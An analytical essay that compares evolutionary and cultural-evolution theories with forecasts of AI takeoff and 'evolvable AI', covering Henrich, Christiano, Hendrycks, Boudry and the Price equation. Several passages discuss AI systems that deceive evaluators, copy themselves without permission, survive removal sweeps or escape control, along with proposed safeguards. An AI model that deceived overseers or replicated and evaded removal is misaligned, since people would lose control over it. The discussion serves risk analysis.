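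*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models the feedback mathematically and in a simulation. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, with no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others. A larger brain can hold more knowledge but lowers the chance of survival, while knowledge raises it. The young can learn alone or from their parent, and evolution can add a second period in which they learn from more successful adults in the group.

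The mathematical model predicts that relying heavily on learning from others is beneficial only when copying is accurate enough, relative to what an individual could discover alone, and when there are teachers with different amounts of knowledge to choose from. In the model, a human-like take-off in brain size and knowledge happens only under a narrow set of conditions, and a species that loses accurate copying evolves smaller brains again. Because the model assumes that bigger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge aids survival, it can show that feedback between brain size and knowledge is possible, but not that it happened.

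Comparisons between living species fit the idea. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites studies in which primates with larger brains tend to learn more from each other, live longer, form larger groups and innovate more. These are correlations, and large brains could have made social learning possible as easily as social learning could have driven brain growth. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* names two main rival explanations for runaway brain growth. One is cultural, and the other is a contest in which individuals needed ever better brains to outwit each other, which is close to the story of politics and rivals that Yudkowsky told in 2008.

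Henrich's account also makes it harder to treat brains and transmission as rival explanations, because each caused the other to grow. But he told Patel that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years, perhaps because people specialise and no longer need to know everything themselves. Farming, writing and industry all developed during that period, so larger brains cannot explain the fastest part of humanity's rise.

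Culture sometimes spread because one group replaced another, rather than by borrowing. The Inuit expanded from Alaska to Greenland with bows, dog sleds and boats, and in Henrich's account they exterminated the Dorset people, who had no bows. The Dorset had probably once had better technology, but began to lose it after they spread out and lost contact with each other. Henrich says that groups sometimes copied a neighbour's tools and sometimes died out before they could. The Inuit expansion is closer to Darwin's inventive tribe than to Hanson's picture of human history.

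### Christiano and Ngo on what evolution selected for

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason for doubting that AI will repeat the human leap. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. A few simple changes might have made them much better at these, but natural selection favours whatever helps an individual reproduce now. A chimpanzee would have gained little by passing on a discovery, even if its descendants might one day have ruled the world. When circumstances changed and cultural skills began to help individuals reproduce, selection favoured those skills and they improved quickly.

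AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. Christiano therefore expects them to build and sell an AI with mediocre scientific ability before they can build one with great ability. His test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

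In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines Christiano's argument. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If Christiano's argument requires both to be true, and the two are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of holding. Ngo stresses that the numbers are very rough, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

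He considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture:

- It may not be much use to a species with weaker general and social skills (40 per cent).
- It may be useful, but selection on individuals does not directly favour it (45 per cent).
- It may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15 per cent).

Only the second fits Christiano's view well. Ngo supports the first with work by Lewis and Laland on copying errors. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, a chain of transmission lasts about ten steps on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts about twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI abilities might jump for a similar reason. Ngo notes against the second that chimpanzees help each other in some ways, so selection on individuals does not completely prevent cooperation.

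Ngo also doubts that developers will look in the right places. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. He suspects that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. If an overlooked idea makes better use of computing power, discovering it late could matter more than discovering it early, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and so train AIs on tasks that are easy to measure instead.

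These are good reasons to expect some surprises, but a field can make mistakes without repeating evolution's particular mistake. Christiano's point is that if developers reward usefulness, and a crude form of some ability is already useful, even clumsy developers have a reason to improve it step by step. The argument is weaker for abilities that have no value until they are nearly complete.

In comments published alongside his conversation with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could later build nuclear plants. He inferred that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. He granted that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim at generality, but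 called Christiano's case for smooth progress an argument from ignorance.

How much the nuclear plant example proves depends on where humans got the ability to build one. Yudkowsky credits the brain's generality, with some help from later ways of thinking that required no change to the brain. Henrich credits mostly those later additions. General reasoning and cumulative culture appeared in the same lineage at roughly the same time, so we cannot tell from the human example alone how much each contributed.

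### Learning that outlasts a session

Training changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights usually stay fixed once developers release the model. The model can still learn from the text it is processing, and may work out something new during a long task, but that knowledge disappears when the session ends unless someone saves it. In this respect, a model in use is rather like the animals in Pope's argument.

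Pope thought AI lacked a blocked channel, but some of his readers saw one in AI's limited ability to keep learning without new data. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them any new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved in a comparable way by playing board games against itself, and surpassed the best human players within days. If someone found a reliable way for a general AI to keep learning like this, its abilities might rise very quickly. Researchers call the broader goal continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge after its release without losing what it already knows.

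Others replied that continual learning is one improvement among many. They said that developers already have crude versions, and that ordinary training is a better use of computing power while good data is still available. This is Christiano's argument again. If it is right, weak forms of continual learning will be in wide use before strong ones exist.

Knowledge could also pass between copies of the same AI. In the 2025 interview, Patel suggested that AIs could have an advantage over humans in social learning as large as the one humans had over other primates. They could copy everything one of them knows, without spending years teaching the young. A company could copy its most effective team a thousand times. Henrich found the idea interesting but said he had no strong opinions about it. He pointed out that many human innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and that practices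 copied too exactly may no longer work when conditions change. He said that keeping many different versions could solve the second problem.

As an invented example, if a developer ran 100,000 copies of a model for a week, the copies would accumulate more than 1,900 years of experience between them. If 1 per cent of that could reach every copy, each would gain about 19 years' worth a week. The real gain would be much smaller, since copies that do similar work learn many of the same things. Pope could also reply that even this much unshared experience is tiny compared with the billionfold gap he sees in evolution.

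Developers can already let AI agents pass on some of what they learn by saving notes for later sessions or other agents. Notes convey facts better than skills, much as a recipe leaves out what a cook knows by feel. Updating the model's weights could pass on skills too, but new training can damage old abilities, and combining what thousands of copies have learned is harder than collecting their notes.

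### What each explanation implies for AI

The predictions below follow from the explanations, though Henrich himself has made no such forecast.

| Cause of the human leap | What it suggests for AI | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Brains crossed a threshold (Yudkowsky) | A small design change could bring a sudden, broad rise in ability | Large gains on unrelated tasks without much more data or computing |
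| Culture saved learning that death had destroyed (Pope) | No similar jump unless developers are discarding learning on a vast scale | Continual learning arrives and speeds progress only modestly |
| Culture and brains improved each other (Henrich) | Progress depends heavily on how AIs share and vary what they know | Connected groups of AIs outdo a stronger AI working alone |
| Selection turned to culture late (Christiano) | Steady progress in the abilities that developers reward | Weak versions of new abilities are widely useful before strong ones appear |

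More than one of these accounts could be right. Steady improvement in memory could carry a group of AIs across the threshold at which its knowledge starts to grow without limit, so Christiano could be right that each component improves gradually but wrong that overall progress will be gradual. If continual learning arrived suddenly and in a strong form, Christiano would have been wrong about how developers make progress, but Pope's account would still allow a jump if enough unused learning had built up.

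Whether such a jump put one developer far ahead would depend on how the AIs stored their knowledge. If they kept it in plain-text notes and the notes leaked, rivals' models could use them. Changes to the weights would directly help only copies of the same model or its close relatives, so that knowledge would spread quickly within one lineage but hardly at all outside it.

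## Whether AI could evolve as bacteria do

A bacterium that picks up an antibiotic-resistance gene from an unrelated species can survive the drug, and its descendants inherit the gene. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems may soon evolve in a similar way. Hanson had expected borrowing to keep rivals level, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect it to make AI evolve faster and become harder to control.

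The abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines "evolvable AI" as AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can all change through Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires that copies differ, that later copies inherit those differences, and that some versions leave more copies than others.

### Borrowed parts and inherited learning

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks discusses the paper in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), where he compares an AI that finds useful code and builds it into itself with a bacterium that copies a resistance gene from another lineage. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes other channels of transfer in the paper, including merged models and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change what a model does. An adapter usually works only with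 the model it was made for and closely related models, but code and written instructions can work almost anywhere. This weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that AIs would be too different to use each other's improvements, because two AIs can run the same program even if their concepts of an apple differ.

The three authors also expect AIs to pass on what they learn. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Under Darwinian inheritance, a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strength he gains from his work. *Instrumental succession* applies the term to the training of language models, in which the words and phrases people use most are built into the model. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also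 improve itself by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

Lamarckian inheritance is different from borrowing between lineages. If a model passed everything it learned to its own successors and nothing to a rival's, its inheritance would be Lamarckian but purely vertical.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mathematically compares the speed of Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. In its model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its individuals choose that action. A lineage whose members all chose the first action would die out as soon as the second one succeeded.

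A lineage in which the fraction is *f* instead loses, on average, this much logarithmic growth per generation:

*R* = *p* × ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.5, *R* is about 0.08, so the lineage falls behind a perfectly adapted one by about 8 per cent per generation. Under Darwinian selection, individuals don't change their behaviour, and the population improves only as the better lineage displaces the other. With these invented numbers, the better lineage typically takes about 56 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, and about 168 if it starts at one in a million. If everyone in each generation instead learns enough to halve the remaining distance to 0.7 and passes the improvement on, the loss falls below 0.05 per cent after four generations, however rare the best behaviour was at the start.

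In Lo and Zhao's third mechanism, the agents also produce several variants of themselves and keep the best. This is faster still, but each added variant helps less. Even at best, a hundred variants increase speed only about twice as much as ten do. If the agents choose between variants with a faulty test, having more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. All this speed comes from changes within lineages. Borrowing between lineages would add to it, because a lineage could take an improvement without having to discover it.

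### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the danger depends largely on who controls copying. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever helps them reproduce spreads.

AI developers have used the first kind of evolution since the 1960s, when researchers began writing genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and vary them. Breeding can also involve a lot of borrowing. Lo and Zhao recount that in September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. People chose the problem and the standard of proof, but the agents freely shared their findings and built on the promising ones. They reached a solution in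 about 88 hours and took another 17 to put it in a form a computer could check.

Tierra is an example of the second kind. It is a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody sets a goal for them. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, but all of them stayed inside the simulation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are gradually approaching the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have descendants. He is right about the system as its designers built it, and the system shows that a machine can rewrite itself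 many times without escaping human selection.

The three authors think that even breeding could go wrong. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect who controls their reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

If a system reproduced without permission, attempts to remove it would favour the versions best at surviving removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a billion copies, a thousand of which can evade detection, and each sweep destroys 99 per cent of the rest. After three sweeps, about a thousand ordinary copies would remain, and the evaders would have gone from one in a million to half the population. If ordinary copies could acquire the evaders' code between sweeps, resistance would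 spread even faster.

Such systems would not need human-level intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The authors think a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. The paper's title warns of a new "major transition" in evolution, a term for rare changes such as the origin of multicellular life. Brooks counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

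The paper proposes that governments control replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change the pressures that determine which systems succeed. It calls for complete central human control over AI reproduction. This follows from its argument, since incomplete control would select for systems that escape it. But nobody has such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

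### Hendrycks's earlier argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already argued that competition between companies and between armies would be enough to produce dangerous AIs. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so companies that use the first will tend to outcompete those that use the second. As people hand over more decisions to the most effective systems, they gradually lose control.

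Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. He calls the second condition retention and interprets it very broadly to include direct copies, modified versions, AIs that imitate other AIs, and new models that developers train from scratch with a familiar design and data.

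One of Hendrycks's examples is plainly a case of borrowing. Microsoft issued the last version of its Internet Explorer browser in 2022 and turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's rival browser, Chrome. Microsoft's line of browsers survived, but with technology from another lineage. Hendrycks counts this as a success for Chrome's information.

His argument therefore requires only that later AIs come to resemble successful earlier ones, whether through vertical or horizontal transmission. But the route affects which traits spread together. A company that builds on an entire model gets its unwanted traits along with its abilities, while one that borrows a single component may leave the unwanted traits behind if it can tell which parts cause them. Borrowing could thus either filter out selfish traits or spread them more widely, and we can't predict which from Lewontin's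 conditions.

Hendrycks also sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection. He argues that developers choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all commercial AI development can count as natural selection.

### Boudry's case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions hold for dog breeding as well as for life in the wild, but the expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no one chooses which individuals reproduce. Breeders of many kinds of dog have selected for obedience and killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. They do not mean it is safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill. But competition need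 not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety.

In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, traits pass only from parents to offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that when AI developers share improvements across lineages, descent becomes tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same sharing of improvements.

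Bacteria count against Boudry and Friederich on this point. Resistance genes cross between species, and they still spread because antibiotics kill cells that lack them. This is natural selection by any definition, but it favours the gene wherever it is, and no single lineage need benefit for long. If AI companies borrow heavily from one another, selection may be much more useful for predicting which pieces of code will end up in every company's models than which company's models will dominate. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who does the selecting, and their case is stronger there.

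Boudry made the same case against the PNAS paper in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published on 19 May 2026, and in a short letter to PNAS in July. He denies that intelligence brings a wish to escape. Developers have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs now play far better than any human yet are no harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, whereas developers now give AI agents the means to write code and operate other computers.

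The PNAS paper pointed out that control over AI is often dispersed. Companies may select for obedience, but users can modify open-weight models, and online platforms may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters. Boudry answers that most domestication worked this way, with thousands of farmers each choosing for themselves, and that varied aims make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. He compares AI built to be addictive to cigarettes, whose harms come from human greed rather than blind evolution. On this view people are to blame, but the harm could be just as great as if blind evolution had caused it.

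He thinks some AIs will probably escape and reproduce at some point. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that when experts disagree about a risk this large, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, without understanding its workings, and so may miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing the failure, but at 10 million uses a day the system would fail about ten times daily. They also worry that deception could give an AI leverage over people. They cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, and say that evolution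 has not caused this yet but that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended a COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He points out that breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He thinks a language model that appears to deceive someone is reproducing a pattern in human writing and has nothing to gain, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His main disagreement with the PNAS paper is about how close the danger is.

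### Which dangers require a loss of control

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) offers a way to test Boudry's claim about deception. In its model, AIs design their own successors, but people decide how much computing power each AI gets. The designs form a tree whose branches never merge, and the AIs do not communicate, so lineages do not borrow from one another.

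Fitness need not rise in this model, since a program could keep designing worse successors. Harris therefore also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness then approaches the highest level that any reachable design can have. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception. For example, if fitness is the sum of the two, an AI with 8 points for ability and 3 for deception is fitter than an honest one with 10 for ability.

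So selection can favour deception even while people fully control copying. Boudry is right that developers select against deception when they catch it, but they unknowingly select for it when it goes unnoticed and improves a model's score. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgement. That would help only if the tasks measured the right thing, given Lo and Zhao's findings on faulty tests.

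The other dangers can be sorted in the same way.

| Predicted danger | Does it need selection outside human control? | Does it need borrowing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes far faster than organisms do | No | No, but borrowing adds speed |
| AIs that deceive their evaluators succeed | No, if the evaluators miss it | No |
| One flawed component reaches many unrelated systems | No | Yes |
| Attempts at removal favour AIs that are harder to remove | Yes | No, but borrowing spreads resistance |
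| Self-copying AIs take resources that people need | Yes | No |

The flawed component is the only danger that depends on borrowing, and it could arise through ordinary commerce. Suppose fifty companies want very different AIs but all adopt the same free tool for storing an agent's memories. If the tool has a hidden flaw, so do all fifty products, and withdrawing the original leaves the copies in use. Boudry's argument that many breeders with different aims make a common outcome unlikely does not apply here, because people with different aims can still want the same part.

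Resistance to removal is different because, if people control all copying, the few systems that survive an attempt to remove them leave no descendants. Antibiotic resistance is hard to stop because bacteria both borrow genes and reproduce on their own. AI developers already borrow a lot, so the comparison with bacteria depends mostly on whether AI systems start reproducing by themselves.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when that is close. They would assess whether a system can:

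- start new copies of itself
- keep changes to its memories, tools or code
- produce new variants
- face pressures that favour some variants over others
- reach outside resources such as web browsers and cloud computers

Rana and Singh would then allow a system to be released only under explicit conditions. The AI must not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Other conditions include running the system in an isolated environment and testing beforehand that people can shut it down. They call for measurable thresholds but give no figure for how much variation or memory is too much.

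They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record where prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models came from. These records would show a tool that came from another company, which a list of each model's predecessors would miss. A developer who found a flaw in a part could then trace the systems that had borrowed it, as long as the borrowers had kept records too. People who meant to release a dangerous agent would have little reason to keep them.

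## The case against using evolution to predict technology

Hanson, Hendrycks and Müller disagree about which parts of evolution resemble technical change. Some critics think the whole comparison fails, whether traits pass down within lineages or cross between them, because technology has no reliable counterpart to genes, offspring or fitness. They accept that technology changes and that people copy it, but argue that an evolutionary model can only describe the changes afterwards, not forecast them.

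### Units, inheritance and power

*Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), by the historian Joseph Fracchia and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, argues that culture does not evolve. Lewontin's opposition is unexpected because Hendrycks's argument about AI rests on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version of these conditions perhaps the most commonly cited.

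Fracchia and Lewontin complained that culture has no agreed units. Biologists can identify genes and count them. Theorists of culture have proposed counterparts, such as Richard Dawkins's "meme", but have not settled on one. A steam engine could be a single unit or a hundred ideas about valves, boilers and metals, and any count of what spread depends on which unit is chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* still finds "few signs of consensus" about what it is that evolves.

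Culture also has no fixed law of inheritance. A parent with two versions of a gene normally passes on each with a probability of one half, whatever the gene does, so biologists can calculate the likely results of a cross. There is no such rule for the chance that children will keep their parents' religion, or that an engineer will adopt a rival's method. Acerbi and his co-authors had to choose a value for *b*, the chance that a child takes the new trait when its parents differ, before they could calculate how fast a trait spreads from parents to children. Someone would have to measure *b* separately for each trait and society, and it might change afterwards.

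Finally, power and institutions often decide what spreads. A government can make a language compulsory in schools, and a company can buy a competitor and shut down its product. In a model that only counts how many people use each alternative, the one that spread will look fitter. Fracchia and Lewontin doubted that the metaphor of evolution explained anything that ordinary history could not. In lectures at the Santa Fe Institute in 2003, Lewontin argued that Darwinian models of culture were a dead end.

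The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that evolutionary biologists already combine general principles with the particular history of each species, and that students of culture can do the same. His theory also covers power, since *The Theory of Cultural and Social Selection* distinguishes between behaviour that people learn from one another and behaviour that institutions impose on them, and applies selection to both. Fracchia and Lewontin were not persuaded. Runciman complained that they had ignored what he thought an especially clear example, evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others are doing.

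Runciman could have added that Darwin wrote the *Origin of Species* without a correct theory of inheritance. An evolutionary account can therefore be valuable without one, but Darwin was mostly explaining the past, whereas a forecast about AI needs numbers. Naturalists could at least count offspring, but the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2017) observes in *Hanging On To The Edges* that, after some forty years of theory, sociology and history journals are not full of measurements of cultural fitness.

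### How little selection companies undergo

Yudkowsky set strict limits on evolutionary models in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a year before he compared AI's rise with the human lead over chimpanzees. He was responding to Perry Metzger's claim that selection will operate wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objects that this claim leaves out how much selection there will be.

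In his example, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread. It survives that long because cells copy DNA with only about one error per hundred million bases per generation. Once the gene is common, another gene that depends on it can spread, and complex organs require many such steps.

Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally produce spin-offs, but a spin-off has different managers and may not resemble its parent much. Suppose each spin-off inherits half of what makes its parent distinctive. After four generations, only a sixteenth is left, and the cumulative effect of steady selection could never exceed twice its effect in a single generation. If a generation lasted twenty years, 768 generations would take more than 15,000 years.

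Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies, so the survivors tend to be better run. Yudkowsky compares this with stars. Those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but new stars don't copy the ones that lasted. He roughly estimates that human intelligence contributes about a thousand bits of information to a company's design, and that avoiding bankruptcy adds only a handful more.

Exact copying would not be enough to produce complex adaptations either. Yudkowsky considers nanodevices, tiny machines that could copy themselves perfectly for thousands of generations. Their makers could encrypt the instructions so that a single error would scramble them. The machines would multiply without useful variation, so selection would have almost nothing to act on. Complex adaptations require variation, faithful inheritance, a lasting link between traits and reproduction, and repeated replacement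 of much of the population by new individuals.

Anyone with the weights can copy an AI model exactly, so AI models meet one requirement that companies fail. But exact copies don't vary, and developers design most new variants. The essay therefore gives little support to forecasts that today's AI will evolve as bacteria do. It leaves open what would happen in the ecosystem scenario of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, where systems vary and reproduce by themselves.

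One reader pointed out that selection can be dangerous without producing anything complex. If self-copying machines have a switch that stops them from multiplying, the copies of one machine with a broken switch could soon outnumber all the others. This is a fair correction, and the PNAS paper raises a related concern about systems that survive attempts to remove them.

Another reader observed that companies copy successful ideas from each other without reproducing. A third replied that they do so less than people suppose, noting that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control despite decades of effort by W. Edwards Deming and others. In his essay, Yudkowsky considers only what a spin-off inherits from its parent company. He makes a good case that vertical transmission between companies is weak, but that makes horizontal transmission the more important route, however slow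 it is.

The essay is consistent with his later comparison with chimpanzees, because he used it as evidence of how much a change in brain design might achieve and never suggested that AI projects reproduce.

### The Price equation

Yudkowsky's argument relies on an equation that George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, published in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

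Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

- *z* is the trait, such as height, and z̄ is its average. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- *w* is an individual's fitness, meaning its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. To calculate it, multiply *w* by *z* for each individual, take the average, and subtract w̄ × z̄.
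- Δ*z* is the difference between an individual and the average of its offspring. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of *w* × Δ*z* over all the parents, so parents with more offspring count for more.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the two parts of evolutionary change selection and transmission. Selection changes how common the existing types are, and transmission covers all other change.

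Suppose that four companies each sell one type of lamp. The next generation has eight types. Engineers base each on one of the original four and make it 30 lumens per watt more efficient.

| Lamp | Efficiency (*z*) | Successors (*w*) | Efficiency of each successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | none |
| B | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 70 |

Average efficiency rises from 25 to 62.5, a gain of 37.5. The average of *w* × *z* is 65. Subtracting the average fitness times the initial average efficiency (2 × 25) gives a covariance of 15, and dividing that by the average fitness gives 7.5 for selection. The average of *w* × Δ*z* is 60, and dividing that by the average fitness gives 30 for transmission. One fifth of the gain came from better lamps having more successors, and four fifths came from the engineers' work.

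### Why design defeats the forecast

In biology the transmission term is usually close to zero. Cells copy DNA faithfully, and mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, so offspring don't differ from their parents in any consistent direction. Engineers, by contrast, change the previous design on purpose. Besides the inheritance of acquired traits, Lamarck's theory included this kind of directed variation, because he thought organisms changed to meet their needs.

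The equation can't forecast what the engineers will do. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any set of numbers. Nobody can fill in those numbers until the new generation exists. Critics have compared it to the football joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know that. He values the equation as a definition of selection and agrees that it predicts nothing.

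When transmission is close to zero, however, knowing about selection is enough to make a forecast. A farmer who knows which cows will have calves, and how closely calves resemble their parents, can estimate the next generation's milk yield. The same method would have forecast an average of 32.5 for the lamps, when the actual average was 62.5. Even someone who knew in advance which companies would flourish would have missed most of the improvement, because it depended on discoveries the engineers had not yet made.

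Selection need not even push in the direction of the change. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five members of the previous one. He ran three versions:

- Singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average.
- Learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some details, which made the songs slightly simpler.
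- Singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that the songs still became simpler.

The three graphs of average complexity look almost the same. In the last version, songs became simpler even though selection favoured complexity. A steady rise in AI test scores could likewise come either from strong developers displacing weak ones or from every developer improving its own models.

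Laboratory experiments suggest that transmission shapes much of real culture too. In a typical experiment, one person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third. Each person has exactly one successor, so there is no selection. Similar chains have nevertheless produced regular grammar and the rhythms common in human music, within a few steps and with little prompting from the experimenters. Nettle is cautious about whether such experiments represent culture outside the laboratory.

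*Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, by El Mouden, André and colleagues, acknowledges that scholars have no agreed formal definition of cultural fitness and offers one based on the Price equation. *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* goes further, claiming that a version of the equation is the fundamental law of cultural evolutionary theory. It grants that the equation lacks definite empirical content but recommends it as a powerful tool for finding the causes of cultural change. Researchers can use it this way where they have good records. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies it to artefacts that people modify together, separating people's choice of what to build on from the changes they then make. This is useful for studying the past, but someone forecasting AI would need to know the changes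 before anyone had made them.

### Inheritance from many parents

Borrowing causes a further difficulty because Gardner's derivation assigns each offspring to exactly one parent. This works even for animals with two parents if a biologist treats each successful egg or sperm as the offspring, since each comes from one animal. A new machine has no equivalent of an egg or sperm, and its designers may have taken ideas from a dozen earlier machines.

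Suppose two companies sell lamps with efficiencies of 20 and 40, and each then brings out one new model. The second company repeats its old design and the first company copies it, so average efficiency rises from 30 to 40. If an analyst counts each new lamp as the offspring of the same company's old one, selection contributes nothing and transmission contributes 10. If the analyst counts both new lamps as offspring of the better design, selection contributes 10 and transmission nothing. Both calculations are correct, so borrowing can count as either selection or transmission in the equation, depending on how the analyst assigns parentage.

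Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, derived a broader equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants. It can include newcomers with no ancestors in the population, which the original equation cannot, and it adds a term for differences in how many ancestors the descendants have. If the two lamp companies had repeated their designs and a firm from another industry had introduced a lamp with an efficiency of 90, the average would have risen from 30 to 50. Neither company would have gained successors or improved its lamp, so the new term would account for the whole rise.

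Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, instead gives every link between ancestor and descendant a weight. Each of a mammal's parents has a weight of 0.5, and a male honeybee's mother has a weight of 1 because he has no father. A designer who took a tenth of a machine from a rival could give that rival a weight of 0.1. But someone has to work out that share, and Borgstede concedes that influence will often be hard to measure.

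Nettle doubts that the idea of a parent always makes sense. If one researcher suggests a theory, a colleague drafts a paper, and the two correct each other for months, neither is the parent of the other's final view. He quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. This makes it hard to measure fitness among AI developers, who read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. It matters much less when tracing whether and when a particular method reached a particular company.

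### Evolution as a model of how people build AI

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to a narrower use of evolution, as a model of how people will create general AI. In that model, an automated search produces most of the design of an intelligent system, as natural selection produced the design of the brain. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. Training would then correspond to a brain's learning during its lifetime, not to the brain's evolution.

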